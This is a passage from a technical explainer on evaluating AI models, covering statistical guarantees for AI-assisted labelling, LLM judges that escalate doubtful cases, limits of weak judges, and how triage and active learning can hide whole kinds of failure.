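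A tester also has to consider the failure rate when choosing ε. The error is measured over the whole dataset, including expert-labelled items, so in the worked example a tolerance of 10% would permit the label "pass" for all 1,000 tests. A tolerance of 2% would permit 20 wrong labels, which could be all 20 failures of kind B. Because users can define the error, a tester could count only false passes, or give them more weight than false fails.

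#### How many expert labels it saves

Candès and colleagues tested the method on datasets that experts had already labelled in full, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with ε and α both set to 5%. For the three text tasks, the predicted labels came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, which also reported its confidence. For ImageNet, a large collection of photos, they came from an older image classifier. The last two columns give results for a simpler rule, under which an expert labels every item where the model's uncertainty is 10% or more.

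| Task | Error with AI labels only | Expert labels saved | Saved by the fixed rule | Error of the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| Objects in ImageNet photos | 21.7% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 3.2% |

The method stayed within the 5% tolerance on all four tasks. The fixed rule exceeded the tolerance on two tasks and did slightly better than the method on the other two, but a user without the expert labels could not have known which result to expect.

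The number of labels saved depends less on the model's accuracy than on whether it is uncertain about the items it gets wrong. The error rates for misinformation and ImageNet were similar, but the method saved more than three times as many labels on ImageNet. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is confident but always wrong about one group of items, and unsure but always right about another. Experts would then label the whole second group, even though the model's labels for it were already correct.

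Correcting the uncertainty scores reduces this waste. For the articles on political bias, adjusting GPT-4o's scores separately for five groups of news sources raised the share of labels saved from 13.7% to 16.7%. Combining GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped more. Alone, GPT-4o saved about 14% of the labels and Claude about 8%. A small program that learned which model to rely on for each article, and how uncertain the result was, saved about 42%.

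### Judges that pass doubtful cases to a person

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies a similar idea to language models that judge other models' outputs. A judge picks the better of two outputs only if its confidence is above a cut-off. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge, and a person handles any case that no judge decides. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the cases that the judges decide. Jung and colleagues set the cut-offs using 500 comparisons that people had already labelled and the same type of upper bound as in the numerical example above, with a risk of 10%.

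The judges' own confidence did not reliably predict whether people would agree with them. GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models, overestimated how often people would agree with it, both when asked for its confidence and when the researchers used the probability it gave its answer. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge up to five times, each time with a few labelled examples from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities. The resulting confidence was lower when the examples led the judge to different answers. On one benchmark, this method cut the average gap between confidence and human agreement from about 22 percentage points to 9.5.

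The table shows the results for comparing summaries when the target was 90% agreement. Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times, dividing the data differently each time.

| Method | Comparisons judged automatically | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| It judges only when at least 90% confident | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Cut-off set from observed agreement, without a margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
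| Three judges in turn, with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two methods judged almost the same share of the comparisons, but the one without the margin met the target only about half the time. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the full method judged 63.2% of the cases and met the target in 91.0% of runs. These judges are now old, but the method works with any judge, and better ones should leave fewer cases for people.

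Agreement is a reasonable target when a judge compares two outputs, because either could be better, but it is a bad target for pass-or-fail tests that mostly pass. In the worked example, a judge that always answers "pass" agrees with the tester 90% of the time and would meet either target. A tester can avoid this by applying the bound only to tests the judge passes, with a tolerance well below the failure rate.

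A method can also accept a model's work without any such bound. Brunello and colleagues used a language model to find errors in translations from English into logic, and had it rewrite the translations it rejected. On one dataset, 42.5% of the original translations were wrong. Their method raised the share of correct ones to 90% after people had reviewed about 20% of the dataset, compared with more than 76% when people reviewed it without guidance. But reviewing 20% of the dataset could raise the share from 57.5% to at most 77.5%, so the rest of the gain must come from the model's own corrections, which nobody had reviewed. The researchers could measure the result only because they had already checked the whole dataset by hand.

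Another option is to replace only part of a person's judgement. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model scored all ten, and their method chose three for a person to score as well. It favours aspects where people's scores vary in ways the model's scores don't predict, and where that variation affects the overall verdict. A model that is always too generous by the same amount does no harm, because a constant error is easy to correct.

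On up to 3,408 conference papers, answers about three aspects predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well as answers about all ten. However, another language model extracted these answers from existing reviews instead of reviewers answering the questions directly, which probably made the results look better than they would be in practice. A tester judging long conversations could try the same approach, for example by checking the facts themselves and letting a model judge the tone.

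### The limit on what a weak judge can save

Testers may want a failure rate rather than a label for every test. They can have a judge label all the tests, label a random sample themselves, and use the difference between the two sets of labels on that sample to correct the judge's failure rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels testers would otherwise need.

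The limit comes from the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the tester's. At best, a judge makes each human label worth

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many tests the judge reads. The triage classifier in the worked example can serve as the judge. From the numbers of right and wrong predictions,

ρ = (80 × 780 − 20 × 120) ÷ √(100 × 900 × 200 × 800) = 0.5

Each human label is then worth at most 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, random labels, so a tester who would otherwise need 400 random labels to estimate a rate would still need at least 300. This limit does not apply to how well a judge can sort tests, and the same classifier saves far more labels when the goal is to find failures.

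Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with people on at least half the tests but on no more of them than the target model passes. Combined with the judge's labels, each human label is then worth at most two human labels alone. In the worked example, the target model passes 90% of the tests and the classifier agrees with the tester on 86%, so the limit applies. It would also apply to Microsoft's model judges, whose agreement with people was typically no higher than 90%. As target models improve, a judge has to be more accurate to avoid the limit. If the target model passes 99% of the tests, for example, the judge must agree with people on more than 99%.

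High agreement between a judge's labels and the true ones doesn't guarantee any saving. Dorner and colleagues showed that the two sets of labels can be uncorrelated at any level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the judge ranks models correctly. A judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's pass rate by up to 10 percentage points and understate another's by up to 10. If the second model is really better by less than 20 points, the judge may rank it below the first.

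In experiments with two popular benchmarks, each human label combined with a model judge's labels was almost always worth less than two human labels alone, and often much less. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but each human label was still worth less than two when the model being tested was about as good as the judge or better.

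Developers can save more labels with a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the target model, which raises the limit on savings from a factor of two to a factor of four. Such a judge is possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Dividing the tests into groups and correcting the judge separately in each can also help, although in the paper's experiments this rarely more than doubled the value of a label compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups.

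Reliable outside knowledge of the judge's errors might also help, since the proof assumes that the tester has to learn about them from the new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate and can let them differ between groups of outputs. The outside knowledge would have to hold for the model under test, but a judge's errors can change between models.

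### What voids the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that the validation data are a random sample of the tests that the predicted labels will cover. This assumption can fail when the developers update the target model, when the tester moves to a new topic, or when the tests were chosen adaptively.

#### A new version of the target model

A user label applies to a particular output. If an update changes the target model's response to an input, neither the old label nor the error rate that the tester measured on the old responses still applies. The new version may have stopped making the mistakes that the classifier learned to recognise and started making others.

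In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models as judges, each in three ways, to pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult mathematics problem. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Outdated training data were at least partly to blame, because judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them than judges trained on the older ones. The newer answers may also be harder to judge. Training the older judges further on new answers recovered some of the loss.

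A drop of a few points is enough to break a 5% tolerance, but this doesn't always happen. When Jung and colleagues set their cut-offs on some chatbots' outputs and applied them to the outputs of others, the judges still met the target in more than 90% of runs, though they decided slightly fewer cases. The chatbots came from a single dataset, so they may have differed less than two generations of a model do. A tester can find out whether the target is still met only by labelling a new random sample after each update. Old labels remain valid for any test whose output has not changed.

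#### A new topic

Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new answers to training problems and on answers to entirely new problems. The judges were less accurate on the new problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. The new problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so accuracy could drop more on a different topic.

Each topic's classifier needs its own validation data. At 59 labelled tests per topic, the minimum for a 5% bound in a large pool, 20 topics would take at least 1,180. A single sample across all the topics would need fewer labels but would bound only the average error. If the topics are equal in size, the average could be 5% even if 19 topics had no errors and every predicted pass in the other was actually a failure.

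#### Tests chosen adaptively

AdaVision and AdaTest use earlier labels to guide the search for new tests, so the tests in round ten can be quite unlike those in round one. The tester cannot use a random sample from the early rounds to measure the classifier's accuracy on later ones, and should therefore finish generating tests before freezing the classifier and drawing the sample.

The labels that the tester gave along the way cannot fill this role, because most of them are for likely failures. The method of Candès and colleagues can still give a guarantee when some items are more likely to be selected than others, provided that the program sets each item's chance in advance and weights the results accordingly. For example, an error on an item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times. Nobody knows these chances for tests that a person picked from a sorted list, so their labels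 cannot be weighted this way.

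## How can triage hide whole kinds of failure?

In the worked example, all 20 failures of kind B, the compliments that the sentiment classifier labels negative, were among the set-aside tests, so reading more of the flagged tests would not have revealed them. The triage classifier ranks tests by their similarity to failures the tester has already labelled. The tester then labels the top-ranked tests, and those labels train the next version of the triage classifier. This loop can repeat many times without finding a kind of failure that was missing from the first labels.

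### Four rounds of the worked example

Suppose the tester reads the 200 flagged tests in four batches of 50 and retrains the classifier after each batch. The results might look like this:

| Batch | Failures of kind A | Failures of kind B | Share of all failures found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 55% |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 70% |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 80% |

The tester has found 80% of the failures but only one of the two kinds. Each batch contains fewer failures than the last, just as it would if the pool were running out of failures. If the fifth batch contains none, the tester will probably stop.

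Retraining can even push the compliments further down the list. In the earlier example with two numbers per test, u was higher the more plainly a sentence stated someone's identity, and v was 3 if the output was "negative". Every test had a score of u + v − 5. Test 9, a compliment with u = 0 and v = 3, was 1.41 units from the boundary on the pass side. If the tester now labels test 8, a complaint that mentions identity, as a pass, the boundary with the widest margin gives a new score:

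4u + v − 14

Test 9 now scores −11, so it is 11 ÷ √17 ≈ 2.67 units from the boundary and drops from second-last to last of the nine tests. The new label was correct and had nothing to do with compliments, but it made u count four times as much as v, and the compliment in test 9 doesn't mention identity.

### Missing some of each kind or all of one

A second tester might also find 80 of the 100 failures, but with 64 of kind A and 16 of kind B. Both testers have a recall of 80% and a missed-failure rate of 2.5%, and an audit sample of the set-aside tests would contain the same number of failures on average for either tester.

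The second tester has seen both problems. If the developers fix the causes of both, most of the 20 missed failures should disappear too. The first tester's developers will fix only kind A, so the target model will go on labelling the same compliments negative.

The classifier missed all 20 failures of kind B because they have something in common that its training labels didn't cover. A classifier rarely misses a whole kind of failure by chance. If this one had missed each failure independently with a probability of 20%, the probability of missing all 20 would have been 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

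### The tester's first examples

A rare kind of failure can easily be absent from the first labels. If the tester began by labelling 50 random tests from the pool, they would have a 1.4% chance of seeing no failures of kind A and a 35% chance of seeing none of kind B. A tester who starts with only the failures they already suspect may not label any compliments.

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show that a program may never recover from a poor start. In their example, the items lie along a line in four groups, and the program must choose a cut-off and predict one label on each side of it. In terms of tests, the groups are:

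| Position on the line | Share of tests | User labels |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | all pass |
| Left of centre | 5% | all fail |
| Centre | 5% | left half pass, right half fail |
| Far right | 45% | all fail |

If the program starts with ten random labels, there is a 60% chance that none is from the left-of-centre group. In that case, the program places its cut-off in the centre group and requests labels for the tests nearest to it, so all its later labels come from the centre group. It settles on a cut-off that gets the whole left-of-centre group wrong, an error of 5%. A cut-off to the left of that group would have an error of 2.5%. With an unlimited supply of tests, the program would never find this better cut-off, however many labels it received.

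That program uses uncertainty sampling. A tester who instead reads likely failures first would start at the far right and work leftwards. In a pool of 1,000 such tests, they would read 475 failures and then 25 passes before reaching the 50 hidden failures. They would therefore find the hidden group if they kept going, but not if they stopped after 20 passes in a row.

The only early sign of this problem is that one short description, such as "neutral statements about identity", fits every failure found so far. The tester would also see this if the model had no other kinds of failure.

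### Labels from only part of the pool

Even if the first examples are varied, later labels may come from only a small part of the pool. Researchers who train text classifiers call this the missed cluster effect. The program quickly concentrates on the boundary drawn by an early version of the classifier and overlooks whole clusters of relevant documents elsewhere. In *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) found that about a third of the relevant articles in a set of Reuters news were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning.

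*Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007) describes a further experiment by the same researchers. They used 400,001 Reuters articles and trained a support vector classifier for each of 43 categories, starting from five relevant and five irrelevant articles. After 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling, they measured precision and recall on articles kept out of training. The table shows five of the categories.

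| Category code | Relevant articles labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| I36102 | 15 | 100% | 6% |
| I97412 | 22 | 94% | 13% |
| E51 | 67 | 84% | 23% |
| GVIO | 66 | 83% | 54% |
| GCAT | 101 | 90% | 85% |

Missed clusters may not explain all the low recall, especially where the classifier had only 15 relevant articles to learn from. The evidence for missed clusters is stronger for GVIO, where a classifier trained on all the labelled articles in the pool reached a recall of 77%. After 50 rounds, the researchers searched the unlabelled articles for words typical of the labelled ones. The articles they found were about 15 times as likely to be relevant as unlabelled articles overall, and the classifier had wrongly rejected most of the relevant articles found this way.

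A tester in this position would see high precision and have no reason to suspect low recall. Schütze and colleagues conclude that the bias in such labels makes it hard to tell whether a classifier has learned a category. They also give evidence that no method of removing the bias is both general and efficient, although they describe situations where active learning still works.

Other evidence suggests that likely-first reading is less prone to this problem. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a likely-first method for legal searches that can start from a single relevant document and continues until reviewers have found nearly all the others. *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports simulations in which this method achieved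 high recall on each facet of a topic as well as overall.

Those reviewers kept reading until they had found nearly everything, but the tester in the worked example stops after 200 tests. The facets of a legal topic also probably have more words in common than statements about identity and compliments about a town do. The result is therefore more encouraging for related kinds of failure than for unrelated ones.

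### Embeddings that don't capture the difference

Finding one failure of a new kind may not be enough to find the others. In the two-number example, suppose the pool also contains a complaint about traffic that doesn't mention identity, and the target model correctly labels it negative. Because neither number measures whether a sentence praises or complains, the complaint would have u = 0 and v = 3, which puts it at the same point as the compliment in test 9. No boundary, flat or curved, could then separate the complaint, which passes, from the compliment, which fails.

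A real embedding captures much more, but it may still leave out the difference that matters. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) point out that known errors can help find others only if the available features distinguish the different kinds of error. Otherwise, no learning algorithm can do better than a blind search.

The tester can see this problem after labelling a few failures of the new kind. After retraining, compliments that fail and complaints that pass move up the list together, so the tester finds few extra failures. Tests with almost identical scores keep getting opposite labels.

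### Searches steered by past failures

The search for new tests can also miss a kind of failure before any tests are sorted. AdaVision draws up to three earlier tests for each search, using the weight 1 − y·s to favour failures in which the model was confident. Suppose a tool that generates text tests uses the same rule. The tester has labelled 20 failures of kind A and 20 passes, and the target model was 90% confident in each output. Each failure has a weight of 1.9 and each pass 0.1, so the first draw picks a failure 95% of the time. If five of the passes are compliments, a search that draws three tests has about a 4% chance of including any of them.

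The rule works as intended, since Gao and colleagues designed the search to move towards a group of similar failures. AdaVision partly counteracts this focus by also searching close to the topic name and suggesting new topics.

If kind B never enters the pool, neither recall nor an audit sample can reveal it, because both cover only tests in the pool. In the worked example, a pool without the 20 compliments would give a recall of 100% and a clean audit. The tester would see the failure rate rise each round, which looks like progress, while the proposed tests became more alike.

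### Confident errors

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, call a model's low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and its high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". In triage, the unknown unknowns are failing tests that the classifier confidently predicts will pass, such as test 9 after retraining. Uncertainty sampling leaves these tests until last, and a program that automatically records confident predictions will record them as passes first.

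Lakkaraju and colleagues give an example of how a model can become confidently wrong. Suppose its training photos show only black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly, so the model may rely on colour alone and ignore whiskers and noses. It will then confidently label a white dog "cat". In the worked example, the classifier relies on identity in the same way, because all the labelled failures mention identity.

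They also tested whether confident errors occur in groups. In three datasets they removed certain types of item from the training data, such as all dogs that weren't black. In a fourth, they trained models on reviews of electronics and tested them on reviews of books. They then grouped the confident predictions by features and confidence. The errors were concentrated in some of the groups, and their entropy, a measure of how evenly they were spread, was 32 to 37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. In the first three datasets, removing whole types of item partly caused this concentration.

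Attenberg and colleagues found similar patterns in errors that nobody had planned. They studied two classifiers that identify web pages with hate speech or adult content, so that advertisers can avoid them. Random checks would find few of the serious errors. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time on each type of page, someone would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed.

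The researchers therefore paid online workers to look for pages that the classifiers would get wrong, and paid more for errors the classifiers made with higher confidence. For comparison, they also checked a random sample of pages spread evenly across the classifiers' confidence levels.

| Classifier | Errors among pages from workers | Errors among sampled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
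| Adult content | more than 25% | 16% |

In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. The workers' cases followed patterns, since a new model trained on some of them predicted the others fairly well. But the workers and the random sample had found different kinds of error, since a model trained on either set did poorly on the other.

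A tester cannot detect such failures from confidence scores. The tester may first learn of them when a user of the target model complains, or when an audit sample includes a failure that the triage classifier had ranked among the most likely passes.

### Training on artificial failures

When real failures are scarce, developers may insert errors on purpose and train a classifier on them. The classifier may then learn to recognise inserted errors instead of real ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compares inserted and real errors in records of AI agents' work. Failure attribution means identifying which step of a failed run contains the mistake that caused the failure.

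The study used 468 failed runs from a collection called AFTraj. Researchers injected an error in 148 of them, and the agent made the mistake on its own in the other 320. All the runs came from the same broad type of task, so differences between types, such as coding and other work, could not explain the result.

Xu and Gao trained two simple classifiers to pick the turn with the error. The word classifier used the words and word pairs in each turn. The structure classifier used only who produced the turn, its position and length, the length of the run, and whether the turn contained markers for reasoning or actions. They trained and tested each classifier on injected failures and, separately, on natural ones, always testing on tasks it had not trained on. The table shows how often each picked the right turn, with 95% confidence intervals.

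| Type of failure | Word classifier | Structure classifier | Always picking the same turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 64.2% (56.8–71.6%) | 44.6% (36.5–52.7%) | 40.5% (33.1–48.6%) |
| Natural | 58.1% (51.8–64.6%) | 63.1% (55.9–70.1%) | 34.4% (28.3–41.1%) |

The word classifier did 19.6 percentage points better than the structure classifier on injected failures. On natural failures it did 5 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance. Wording therefore helped reveal injected errors more than natural ones.

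This experiment does not show how a classifier trained on injected failures performs on natural ones. In a separate test, a word classifier trained on both types found 65.7% of injected failures and 20.0% of natural ones. But all the coding failures in that test were injected. Among the 68 failures from the same type of task as in the main experiment, the gap was only 12.5 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

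In another experiment, Xu and Gao trained language models to find the faulty step in runs of an agent playing a text-based game. The method used to inject errors also made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step in all but one of the 311 runs. The trained judges found the faulty step in at least 99.7% of runs they hadn't seen. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the faulty step, without changing the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while judges without this training lost at most 9.

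A triage classifier trained on artificial failures could make the same mistake. It would score very well when validated on other artificial failures but rank natural ones low, because they lack the side effects of injection. The tester would then find few failures among the top-ranked real outputs. To check whether the classifier works on natural failures, the tester needs labels on them.

### When concentrating on known failures makes sense

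Failures often occur in groups, so a tester who concentrates on kind A in the worked example finds about four times as many failures as one who reads at random. Concentrating on kind A is the better choice for someone repairing it, because they need many examples to retrain the target model and some left over to check the repair, and kind B doesn't matter for that task.

Gao and colleagues showed that this type of repair can work. They retrained an image classifier on failures that people had found with AdaVision. Its accuracy on new images from the same topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss of overall accuracy on ImageNet. Its accuracy on the retrained categories also rose from 78.0% to 84.0% in five other image collections.

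The tester should not use the same triage classifier to decide whether the repaired model is ready for release. If the repair fixes all 80 failures of kind A and changes nothing else, the 20 failures of kind B remain and 2% of the pool still fails. The classifier still ranks the compliments near the bottom, so the tester will find almost none of these failures.

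## How can unfamiliar failures be kept in view?

A triage classifier that has learned only from failures of kind A will keep ranking the compliments near the bottom. To find them, the tester has to label some tests that the classifier doesn't recommend. AdaVision's duplicate filter and topic suggestions widen the search for new tests, but they don't change how the classifier ranks existing tests. The simplest remedy is to label some randomly chosen tests. Other methods select tests on which two models disagree, tests far from the failures already found, or tests on new topics.

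### Random tests in every batch

The tester can reserve part of each batch for tests drawn at random from those the classifier predicts will pass. In the worked example, 20 of these 800 set-aside tests are failures of kind B. The chance that n random draws include none of them is a product of n fractions:

780/800 × 779/799 × 778/798 × …

It takes 110 random labels to have a 95% chance of finding kind B at least once. Drawing from the whole pool of 1,000 tests would take 138 labels for the same chance.

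On average, the first failure of kind B turns up at the 38th random label. Once the tester has labelled that failure, the classifier can start to rank similar compliments higher, if the embeddings separate them from sentences that pass. An audit sample of the same size is just as likely to include a failure of kind B, but the audit comes after the tester has read the flagged tests.

The table shows the effect of different quotas on a tester who labels 200 tests in four batches of 50.

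| Random tests per batch | Random labels in total | Chance of meeting kind B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 20 | 40% |
| 10 | 40 | 65% |
| 25 | 100 | 93% |

Running ten random tests in each batch leaves the tester no time for the 40 lowest-ranked flagged tests. If those tests fail as often as the last batch in the earlier four-batch example, they contain about eight failures of kind A. The 40 random tests contain one failure of kind B on average, and there is a 65% chance that they contain at least one. That chance of discovering a second problem is probably more valuable than eight more examples of the first to a tester who has already found 72 failures of kind A.

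Very small quotas add few random tests in a pool of this size. At a quota of 5%, the share of random or uncertain items in ASReview's mixture, the tester would need to label 2,200 tests to include 110 random ones. Finding rare kinds of failure also takes many labels. If only five of the 800 set-aside tests showed a particular kind, the tester would need to label 360 at random for a 95% chance of finding it.

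With a random quota, these figures hold however bad the classifier or embeddings are. The methods below can need fewer labels, but they all depend on a model or embedding that could be wrong about unfamiliar failures.

### Testing where two models disagree

*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) presents CoDev, a tool that compares the target model with a simple local model of what the user wants. The user chooses a concept (a rule about a certain set of inputs, such as "religion does not connote sentiment") and gives a few examples with the right answers. CoDev trains the local model on these examples. The local model can learn from very few examples because it only has to be right about one concept.

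CoDev then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-3 writes new inputs from a prompt that favours earlier examples on which the two models disagreed.
2. CoDev selects some of the inputs for the user. An input's chance of selection is proportional to the gap between the two models' predictions.
3. The user discards inputs outside the concept and gives the right answer for the others.
4. CoDev retrains both models.

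Suppose the local model gives two sentences a 90% chance of being neutral, while the target model gives the first 20% and the second 85%. The gaps are 70 and 5 percentage points, so the first sentence is 14 times as likely to reach the user. The user's answer then corrects whichever model was wrong. CoDev stops when a round adds no new examples.

Unlike a triage classifier, which learns what failures look like, CoDev's local model learns the right answers, so it can learn as much from tests the target model passed as from failures. If the tester in the worked example has labelled several ordinary compliments as positive, a local model trained on them might also predict "positive" for "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town". Its prediction would then differ from the target model's, and the tester would see the sentence even though it resembles no known failure.

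But the local model might treat "don't" as a sign of a negative sentence, just as the target model does. Both would then give the same wrong answer, and a search for disagreements would miss it. CoDev therefore sometimes selects inputs on which the models agree, but does so less often as confidence in the local model grows. That decline is risky because models that share a mistake will also agree more and more. A tester could instead reserve a small, fixed share of tests for inputs on which the models agree.

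Khani and Ribeiro describe a second safeguard for projects with several concepts. After each update, CoDev compares the target model with the local models for earlier concepts. A faulty shortcut shared by the target model and one local model is unlikely to fit all the other local models, so this check may expose it.

#### What the experiments found

The most relevant experiment began with a model that identifies duplicate questions. Ribeiro and Lundberg had already used AdaTest to debug it on six concepts until failures became hard to find. Starting from AdaTest's data, CoDev quickly revealed about five more groups of bugs in each concept, with many failures in each group. AdaTest got no matching extra round, so some of the gain may come from searching for longer.

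Khani and Ribeiro also found that repairing one concept can create failures in another. They trained the model on one concept, then on that concept and a second one together, and labelled 50 sentences from the first concept that the two versions answered differently. In one pair of concepts, adding AdaTest's data for the second concept broke 24 of the 50 answers and fixed 2. Adding CoDev's data broke 7 and fixed 5. A tester who has just repaired kind A should therefore look for new kinds of failure as well as those that existed before the repair.

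In another experiment, the concept covered product reviews that mention "battery life" or "my skin". The ten starting examples were misleading because every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. CoDev then added ten examples in each of five rounds, with labels from an AI model that was 98.6% accurate. The table compares these results with those from adding the same number of random reviews that followed the misleading pattern.

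| Training data | Accuracy on reviews that fit the pattern | Accuracy on the whole concept |
|---|---|---|
| No examples from the concept | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| Plain data collection | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

With plain data collection, the model scored almost perfectly on familiar reviews but became slightly worse overall. This method drew only from reviews that fitted the pattern, so it could never have included a positive skin review, whereas GPT-3 could write one. The large gap therefore shows the value of getting tests from a wider source, but is weaker evidence on whether disagreement is a good way to choose among them.

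A fairer test of that rule replaced GPT-3 with a fixed pool of examples and had every method choose the same number from it. The table gives the average accuracy across concepts after ten rounds. The first task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "All small cats like tuna" follows from "All cats like tuna".

| Task | Random selection | Uncertainty sampling | CoDev |
|---|---|---|---|
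| Logical implication, two concepts | 89.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Sentiment of reviews, four product types | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.2% |

CoDev's lead over uncertainty sampling was only 0.3 percentage points on each task. Accuracy after retraining is also an indirect measure of whether a method finds unfamiliar failures, since a tester could find a rare kind of failure without changing average accuracy much. The evidence that CoDev finds unfamiliar failures comes mostly from the debugged model.

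CoDev doesn't require more labels than ordinary triage, but each label must give the right answer instead of just "pass" or "fail". It also needs predictions that a program can subtract from one another, so it suits classifiers better than models that write free text. In a pilot study, four people used CoDev for five to seven rounds. The disagreements gradually moved towards sentences that the users couldn't decide how to label, so the later labels probably took more thought.

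### Rewarding coverage

A search can also look for variety directly if its score rewards it. Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote a search that sorts tests into clusters, draws more from clusters where it has found many failures, and scores one point for each failure. Bansal and Weld (2018) point out in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that this scoring gives a near-copy of a known failure the same value as the first failure of a new kind. When they ran such a search on a classifier of cat and dog photos, most of the first five failures were tabby cats near a cage.

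Bansal and Weld instead score a set of failures by how well it covers the whole pool:

U = Σ cₓ × (similarity of x to the most similar failure found)

The sum runs over every test x in the pool, and cₓ is the target model's confidence in its output on x. Similarity is 1 for identical tests and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. A second failure close to the first adds little to the sum, because the tests around it are already covered.

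Suppose the 200 flagged tests in the worked example all resemble one another, and the set-aside tests include 100 compliments, of which 20 fail. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every confidence is 1 and the similarity between the two groups is 0. If the first failure of kind A has a similarity of 0.9 to the other flagged tests, it adds about 180 points. A second might raise the similarity by 0.05 on average, which adds 10 points. The first failure of kind B would add about 90.

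Which tests will fail isn't known in advance, so the search multiplies the points a test would add by its estimated chance of failing. At a 40% chance, another flagged test is worth 4 points. A compliment is worth more than that if its estimated chance of failing is above 4.4%. The true chance is 20%, but if the estimate is only 1%, the compliment is worth 0.9 points and the search keeps choosing tests of kind A. As kind A becomes better covered, further failures of that kind add fewer points, and the search eventually chooses the compliments. The coverage score makes up for a bad estimate slowly, so testers label extra failures of a familiar kind in the meantime.

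Bansal and Weld's search scored 24 to 46% higher on coverage than Lakkaraju and colleagues' search across four datasets of text and photos. On average, it achieved 61% of what the same step-by-step method scored when given the locations of all the failures. However, Bansal and Weld's search was designed to maximise the coverage score used in the comparison.

A later study, Maurer and Bennette's *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018), reached a less favourable result on the same four datasets. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tests from each dataset and allowed 100 labels per search. Labelling the tests on which the target model was least confident gave a higher coverage score on all four datasets, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had found.

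Maurer and Bennette trace the problem to the score, which uses the target model's confidence on the tests around a failure but ignores its confidence on the failure itself. A search can therefore score well by finding many easy failures on which the target model was already unsure. They propose a different score:

W = Σ log(1 ÷ (1 − c)) − average distance from each test to the nearest failure found

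The sum covers only the failures found, and c is the target model's confidence on each. If that confidence were accurate, a tester would have to read about 3 tests at 65% confidence to find one failure, and 20 at 95%. The reward is the logarithm of this number, so it is 1.05 for a failure at 65% and 3.0 for one at 95%. The second part lowers the score when the failures leave much of the pool uncovered. In Maurer and Bennette's experiments, this search was consistently better than earlier ones at finding failures where the model was overconfident.

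### Combining likely failures with unexplored regions

Robots and self-driving cars are expensive to test, but developers often have a cheap substitute, called a proxy, such as a simulator. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, describe a method that uses a proxy to help choose tests of the real system. It values a possible test x by adding two terms:

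α(x) = μ_CV(x) + I(Zₓ; Rₓ | x, D)

The first term predicts how badly the target system will fail on x. The second measures how much x would extend the region already tested, given the results so far (D).

The prediction starts from a surrogate, a small model that learns from the target's results, much like a triage classifier. The method corrects it with the proxy:

μ_CV(x) = average of (surrogate − β × proxy) over n tests near x + average of (β × proxy) over k other tests near x

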